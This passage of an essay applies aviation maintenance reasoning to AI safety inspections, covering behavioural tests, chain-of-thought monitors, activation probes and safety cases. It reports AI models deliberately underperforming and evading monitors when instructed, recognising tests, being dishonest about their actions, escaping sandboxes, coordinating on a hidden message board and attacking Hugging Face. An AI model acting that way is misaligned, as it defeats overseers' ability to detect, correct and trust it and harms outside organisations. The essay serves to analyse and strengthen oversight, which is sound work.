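| Hazard falls (*k* = 0.6) | 25% |
| Hazard is constant (*k* = 1) | 35% |
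| Hazard rises (*k* = 2) | 43% |
| The agent always or never solves a given task | 50% |

METR had run many of its tasks several times, so Zhao could apply this method to its data. None of the models showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five leading models in METR's original data release, comparisons between separate batches of runs suggested a rising hazard. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

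Zhao's result depends on three strong assumptions. Repeated runs must be independent once the difficulty of the task is fixed, long tasks must have the same spread of difficulty as short ones, and a two-hour task must behave like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. The third assumption can't be tested with METR's data, which never include the same task at two lengths.

The apparent rise may also have little to do with time. Zhao cites another analysis in which 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. This would happen if most tasks were either within an agent's ability or beyond it. The time a human takes might then be a poor measure of difficulty, and the agent's failures might not build up minute by minute. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges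 that in some kinds of work, human time predicts success too weakly for a time horizon to be meaningful.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measures the length of a run by the number of steps the agent takes. It reports that the hazard accelerates during a run and that performance collapses within as few as 16 steps when the agent directs its own work. This contradicts the idea that an agent generally becomes less likely to fail as it goes on. But the hazard curve may look different when measured in steps than in human minutes, and the best test would be to vary the length of one task while keeping everything else the same.

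Whether the hazard rises or falls during an agent's run matters to anyone considering an age limit, such as a restart after a certain amount of work. Like an overhaul, a restart would be useless if the hazard were constant and harmful if it were falling. If the hazard were rising, a restart could help, provided the new run could use the work already done. The evidence is too weak to justify one rule for all agents, but a company could try its own tasks with and without the limit and count the failures.

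Like an airplane's brakes, an agent has more than one function that can fail. It has to finish its task and stay within its instructions. An agent that gives up halfway may have done no harm, while one that finishes may have deleted files it had no permission to touch. METR's curves describe only task completion, so we can't use them to estimate how often an agent will break its instructions or to learn whether any sign would appear beforehand.

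## Whether AI inspections meet the same conditions

AI developers inspect their models much as airlines inspect engines. They test a model for dangerous behaviour before release, and some of them monitor what it does afterwards. The history of maintenance suggests an argument against trusting a clean result too much:

1. Periodic inspection protects only against failure modes that give a usable warning.
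2. Engineers in mature industries have such a warning for only some failure modes, and they learned which ones largely by watching equipment fail.
3. For the gravest AI failures, nobody has established either the failure modes or the warnings.
4. A clean inspection is therefore weak evidence that an AI system is safe from those failures.

This reconstruction puts familiar worries about AI testing into the terms of RCM. The worst failures are those in which an AI system works against the people in charge of it and does harm they can't undo.

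### How much a clean inspection proves

Some failure modes give no usable warning. For example, some of the Google disk drives failed with no error on any of the four strong signals, and the helicopter gear that broke in 2016 did so without shedding metal onto the detectors. This evidence is thin, but a few well-documented cases are enough to show that such failure modes exist. United's 89 percent figure isn't part of this evidence, because it concerns age rather than warning.

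How far a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how likely the inspection was to find the fault. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of containing a dangerous fault, and the inspection never raises a false alarm. If it finds an existing fault with probability *d*, the chance that a model which passes is faulty anyway is

0.1(1 − d) / [0.1(1 − d) + 0.9]

| Chance that the inspection finds an existing fault | Chance that a model which passes is faulty |
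| --- | --- |
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Engineers can estimate *d* for a crack by cutting up parts that inspectors have already examined. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for an AI failure that has never happened. Suppose we think a test is equally likely to find 90 percent of such faults or none of them. One clean result then lowers the chance of a fault from 10 percent to 5.8 percent, but nine more clean results lower it only to 5.3 percent, because repeating the test doesn't help if it can't detect the fault.

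Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most forceful case that developers are in this position, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody understands the result well enough to know what the model would pursue in new circumstances. Developers also have to test a system while they can still switch it off, but the failure Yudkowsky and Soares fear would come after the system had become powerful enough to prevent that. Its good conduct during testing may be little guide to what it does later, and people would not get a second attempt. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test at length on the ground but can't bring back for repair.

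This is a harsher version of Resnikoff's conundrum. An airline that loses one airplane can correct the rest of the fleet, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect no chance to make corrections after the first critical AI failure.

Their case depends on a sharp divide between systems too weak to do lasting harm and systems too strong to control. If capability rises gradually, weaker systems should fail first in smaller ways, and developers can learn from those failures as airlines did. By late 2026 AI developers had some such failures to study. These failures partly test whether AI inspections meet Nowlan and Heap's conditions: a detectable sign, an explicit task that reveals it, and a reasonably consistent interval between that sign and the failure.

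### Testing a model's behaviour

In a behavioural test, a developer gives the model a task and scores what it does. Such a test is easy to make explicit, but it is much harder to show that a bad score is a sign of the failure that matters, or that a good score means the failure isn't coming.

Many safety tests check whether a model refuses a single harmful question. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in a November 13, 2026 paper that such tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model might refuse at first, then give way after the user gradually changes the context. Asking more single questions would not reveal this fault, because it appears only over a longer conversation.

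OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the same problem with a model the company had trained for long tasks. Limited use inside the company produced new kinds of failure that its existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It also worked on the model's alignment, its tendency to act as its developers intend, and added monitoring of whole task runs before letting some employees use the model again.

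OpenAI found that improving the model's results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. This is good evidence for the tests, because the company compared the results with what happened in service, which the inspectors of the Wright R-3350 never did. But OpenAI had to see the failures before it could write the tests. The second premise of the argument describes mature engineering as working the same way, and this method doesn't help with failures that must not happen even once.

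Tests can also detect misaligned behaviour in time to stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was worse than its predecessor in two respects. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal as reporting that the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools that might be unsafe. But the model showed these tendencies openly enough to be scored, so the result doesn't show that the same tests would expose a model that behaved well during testing for the wrong reasons.

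An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test, a problem that mechanical inspection doesn't have. A crack in a turbine disk stays the same size whether or not anyone inspects it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tried to train models out of *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. According to The Decoder, the researchers found signs that the models knew when they were being tested, so it was uncertain whether the improvement was real.

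Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of its tests as tests and always behaves well in those. If it passes 1,000 tests, only about 100 of them could have revealed a fault. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean results would put the true failure rate below about 0.3 percent at 95 percent confidence, but 100 clean results only put it below about 3 percent. Even the 3 percent bound assumes that the unrecognised tests resemble real use.

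Developers can measure how often a model says or otherwise shows that it suspects a test, and OpenAI has proposed a threshold rate above which training would have to stop. This measurement misses any suspicion that leaves no trace in what the developer measures.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. This *chain of thought* can give a warning that behaviour alone does not. If an agent writes that it plans to cheat on a task, a monitor can find the sentence before the agent does anything wrong. The written plan is a potential failure, and the time until the agent acts on it is the P-F interval.

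The sign is useful only if it appears consistently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what appeared in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes went unnoticed when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

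Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do when instructed, not that it evades monitors in ordinary work. The same overview reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Still, if the model can omit a warning, that warning fails the consistency condition when the developer needs it most. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond the chain of thought.

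The drop in monitorability also complicates one of the more encouraging results. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of its coding agent, Codex, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. Either Astra misbehaved less or the monitor caught less of what it did. Suppose Sol had misbehaved seriously in 100 tasks and the monitor had flagged 80 of them. Forty flags for Astra would be consistent with both of these situations:

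| Share of Astra's misbehaviour that the monitor catches | Flags | Tasks with serious misbehaviour | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80%, as for Sol | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 40% | 40 | 100 | 60 |

Astra is twice as safe as Sol in the top row and no safer in the bottom row. People could find out which row is right by reading a sample of the unflagged tasks, but the sample would have to be large. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would contain about one missed case if there were 60 among the 54,000 tasks, and usually none if there were ten, so a reader who found none could not tell the two situations apart. The improvement on OpenAI's other alignment tests makes the top row more plausible, though the company ran those tests on the same model and some of them may share the monitor's weakness.

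How developers build and train a model affects whether its written reasoning stays informative. If an automated grader penalised a model for writing that it planned to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without admitting it. In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI therefore says that graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* explains.

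Astra uses looped Transformers, a more efficient design that alarmed several safety experts interviewed by Fortune (2026). They feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all, though they did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability, which in maintenance terms would be an agreement not to build equipment that nobody can inspect.

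### Measuring what happens inside the model

A model that doesn't write out its intentions must still compute them, so researchers also look for signs of them in its *activations*, the numbers it produces internally as it works. A small 2023 experiment showed that internal measurements can change well before behaviour does.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan, Lieberum and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on a fraction of the possible pairs. The network soon got those pairs right but nearly all the others wrong, which suggested that it had memorised the answers. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose abruptly.

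The researchers analyzed the trained network and found that it computed the sum by converting each number into waves of a few particular frequencies. They then tested saved copies from earlier in training in two ways. They removed everything except those frequencies to see how well the network could do with them alone, and they removed only those frequencies to see how much it depended on them. Both measurements changed gradually over thousands of passes through the training data, well before the jump in accuracy. This means the network was developing the general method while its answers to unseen pairs still looked like guesses.

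So an abrupt change in behaviour can have a long and measurable beginning. But Nanda and colleagues could define their measurements only after they had the finished network and knew which frequencies it used, which means the explicit task in Nowlan and Heap's conditions became available only after the change had happened. For a failure that has never occurred, there is no finished example to analyse. The change in this network was also an improvement at arithmetic, and a developer could not assume that a dangerous tendency in a vastly larger model would grow in as orderly a way.

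By 2026 OpenAI was using internal measurements as part of a monitoring system with several layers, described in its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The lowest layer consists of *activation probes*, small classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Above them, a reviewing model examines what the agent writes and does, and investigative agents look into anything suspicious before it reaches a person. The probes check every *token* (the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step), according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), so the inspection interval is almost zero.

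Frequent checking solves only part of the problem. Developers usually train a probe on examples of the behaviour they want to detect, so it may work well for unauthorised access and data theft, because they now have recorded examples of both. It may not detect a kind of failure it has no examples of, and in that case checking every token would not help.

### The Medicare portal and the attack on Hugging Face

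The events of mid-2026 give a rare chance to look for P-F intervals in real AI failures. On June 18, an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this only in August. From July 11 to 13, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The June event could be seen as a potential failure that somebody should have caught, because it came 23 days before the attack and in both cases an agent got into another organisation's system. If OpenAI had known about it at once, 23 days could have been enough for a pause like the one in August, when the company paused one kind of training for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments.

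Too little is known about the June event to settle the question, so this is an interpretation. A vibrating bearing is itself on the way to seizing, but the agent's entry into the Medicare portal did not develop into the attack on Hugging Face. That entry was already a functional failure for the Australian system. It looks more like the broken bearing rings that mechanics found on other MD-11s before the Louisville crash, in that a failure in one unit may reveal a weakness in every unit of the type.

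The comparison holds only if the two events had a common cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the July attack to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The June event was a warning about OpenAI's agents in general if the same tendency led the agent into the Medicare portal, but not if the agent got in for an unrelated reason.

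Even a prompt report might have changed little. OpenAI writes that it first saw the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security problem and only later as a sign of misalignment. A company that misread an attack of that size could easily have treated a single entry into one portal as a fault to patch. Boeing misjudged its broken rings in a similar way.

The events leading up to the attack include closer candidates for a potential failure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a message board that emerged among the agents, was wiped, and was rebuilt before the attack. METR, which investigated the incident separately, counted over 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged on it. The board was detectable, it preceded the attack, and the same agents were involved in both. Unauthorised communication between agents is a functional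 failure of the isolation but only a potential failure of the whole system, because at that stage nobody outside OpenAI has been harmed.

The warning may have been available for much longer. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) links to an earlier post of his, where he claims in the title that OpenAI trained its models for months while they were coordinating through message boards. If that is right, the P-F interval was long, but no inspection took place during it. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and that monitoring did not cover this kind of evaluation.

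### A measured interval of thirty hours

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity from July with its expanded monitoring on. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to keep them away from other computers. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

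This is the closest thing to a measured P-F interval for a serious AI failure. If the escape counts as the potential failure and the breach as the functional failure, the interval was at least 30.5 hours. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and Help Net Security reports that staff are then expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real violation within another 30 minutes. Allowing an hour for this response leaves about 29.5 hours in which to detect the escape. A reliable daily check would have caught it in time. A weekly check would have had about an 18 percent chance of doing so (29.5/168), and a test before the agents started work would have had no chance, because they had not yet escaped.

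We can't tell from one incident how much the interval varies, and software can act much faster than a crack grows. The table shows the share of failures that would come too soon if the times from escape to harm followed an exponential distribution. The right-hand column assumes an automatic pause after five minutes, a hypothetical figure.

| Average time from escape to harm | Too soon for a one-hour response | Too soon for a five-minute automatic pause |
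| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 hours | 3% | 0.3% |
| 10 hours | 10% | 0.8% |
| 2 hours | 39% | 4% |
| 30 minutes | 86% | 15% |

A more capable agent might need less time, so an interval measured on one model could be too long for the next. An automatic pause gives much more protection when the interval is short, though it also stops harmless work whenever the alert is false. Even without false alarms, monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored activity, according to Help Net Security.

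In September, a model that OpenAI was training exploited a misconfiguration in the company's DNS, the service that translates internet names into addresses, and reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Whether the alert came in time depends on the definition of failure. It came too late to keep the model off the internet, but early enough for someone to investigate before the training run ended. An AI developer has to define failure beforehand, as United did for brakes, or it can describe almost any alert as early.

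### Testing copies until they fail

OpenAI's replay points to an advantage that AI developers have over airlines. Developers can copy a model exactly, return it to an earlier point in a task, change one circumstance and run it again. An engineer can't repeatedly crash the same airplane to see which warning sign came first. If AI systems can fail repeatedly and cheaply in a sandbox, developers might learn how these systems fail, and which signs warn of it, much faster than airlines did with airplanes.

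Simulation is the best objection to the claim that nobody can establish warnings for grave AI failures. It greatly weakens Resnikoff's conundrum, because a simulated catastrophe produces data without killing anyone. United's 727s would have needed decades of flying to rule out a rare failure, but a developer can run a million simulated tasks and, if none fails, conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about three in a million.

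That figure applies only to tasks like the simulated ones. A model that detects the simulation can behave well in all million tasks, and Yudkowsky and Soares would add that no simulation gives an AI system a real chance to escape human control. Even a rate of three in a million would allow 30 failures a day if users gave the model 10 million tasks a day. Because every copy has the same weights, whatever makes one copy fail may make thousands fail at once, much as the 787's generator units would all have stopped together.

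Replaying the July attack was a limited test because OpenAI had expanded its monitoring after the attack, so its engineers knew what they were looking for. Recorded incidents also include only the failures that somebody noticed, so a monitor can detect all of them and still miss kinds that nobody has seen. The same selection bias misleads analysts who study only breakdowns. OpenAI tries to correct for this with simulated attacks, and Business Standard reports that these include attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable the monitors. Because the testers know that a fault is present, they can measure the share the monitor finds. It remains uncertain whether a staged fault resembles one that arises unintentionally in training.

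Time in service can provide some of the evidence that tests can't. When Anthropic audited several of OpenAI's models in 2025, it used an AI agent to conduct thousands of simulated conversations with unusual instructions. Anthropic was not acutely concerned about sabotage or loss of control with any of the models, and was somewhat reassured that they had already been in use for a while. This is reasonable for those models, and airlines gain confidence in engines in a similar way. But developers replace models within months, and a new one may differ in ways that matter. When OpenAI trained a model to work for longer, the company encountered failures that its earlier tests had not captured.

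Easy replay therefore narrows the third premise but does not remove it. Developers can establish warnings for failures they have seen or can stage convincingly, and they have started to do so for unauthorised access. But they have not observed a system that conceals its aims until it has the power to act on them, and they have no way to know whether a staged case is realistic.

### Protection that does not depend on a warning

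Airliners are extremely safe although many of their failures give no usable warning, and an AI system could likewise be safe even if inspection is unreliable. Unreliable inspection therefore doesn't show that a system is dangerous, but it does mean that the developer needs some other reason to believe the system is safe.

Airlines duplicate equipment, retire critical parts early and redesign parts whose failures they can't otherwise control. Each measure depends on knowing details such as how much the lives of turbine disks vary or whether two lugs share a bearing. AI developers can adopt similar measures more easily than they can gain the equivalent knowledge of their own systems.

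In other industries, engineers set out this kind of reasoning in a *safety case*. Anthropic uses the UK AI Safety Institute's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety is probably infeasible and hopes instead for a checkable argument that puts a limit on the chance of catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced systems use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. An inspection result can be evidence in a safety case, but the developer also has to explain why the inspection would have found a problem if there were one.

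OpenAI took up the idea in September 2026, after the summer's incidents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be required before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. *Reinforcement learning* is training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

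Its guidelines combine several kinds of protection, which correspond fairly closely to the options in RCM:

| What RCM does | What OpenAI's guidelines propose |
| --- | --- |
| Redesign the item so that it fails less often | Clean up training tasks and penalise models that exploit them, so that training doesn't reward cheating |
| Limit the consequences of a failure | Run models in sandboxes, and use other models to search for ways out before a training run does |
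| Inspect for signs of coming failure | Monitor runs live, alert a person on call, and pause the run automatically |
| Collect service data and revise the programme | Keep records that agents can't alter, and investigate the cause of each incident |

Only the monitoring depends on a warning. If it misses an agent that is about to attack another company, a sound sandbox still keeps the agent away from that company's computers. Tests of a sandbox can also meet Nowlan and Heap's conditions more easily than tests of a model's intentions, because a tester can define the fault exactly, as a route to the internet, and search for it. But a model found such a route in September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, so the searches were not yet thorough enough.

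By November OpenAI had adopted much of this approach. In its account of its risk management, OpenAI writes that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. It therefore trains its most advanced models without live internet access and uses layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster. As with the two lugs on the MD-11, the benefit depends on the layers failing for different reasons. The reviewing model and the investigative agents both read what the monitored agent writes, so less informative reasoning would weaken both. If each misses 10 percent of dangerous acts independently, the pair misses 1 percent. If half of each one's misses have a shared cause, the pair misses about 5 percent. Probes and sandboxes don't depend on the agent's writing, so they are more useful backups than another monitor that reads it.

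The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. Mowshowitz thinks the industry would be far better off if OpenAI carried them out in full, but he doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He is wary of their reliance on listing risks one by one, which cannot cover a failure that nobody has thought of. RCM's defaults have the same weakness. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), approaching the subject from safety engineering in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise safety cases about AI alignment for diverging from the methods other industries established.

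Mowshowitz's most useful proposal is to count an attempt as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it for strategic reasons. Suppose agents try to leave their sandbox 10 times in one month and 100 times in the next, but better containment keeps the number of escapes at one. Counting only escapes would miss the tenfold rise in attempts. United relied on the same kind of early evidence when it counted CF6-6 engines that mechanics had removed before failure.

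A safety case also needs someone who can reject it. In Mowshowitz's outline of the guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve a run, and all three work for OpenAI. An airline that wanted longer inspection intervals for the CF6-6 had to convince a regulator first.
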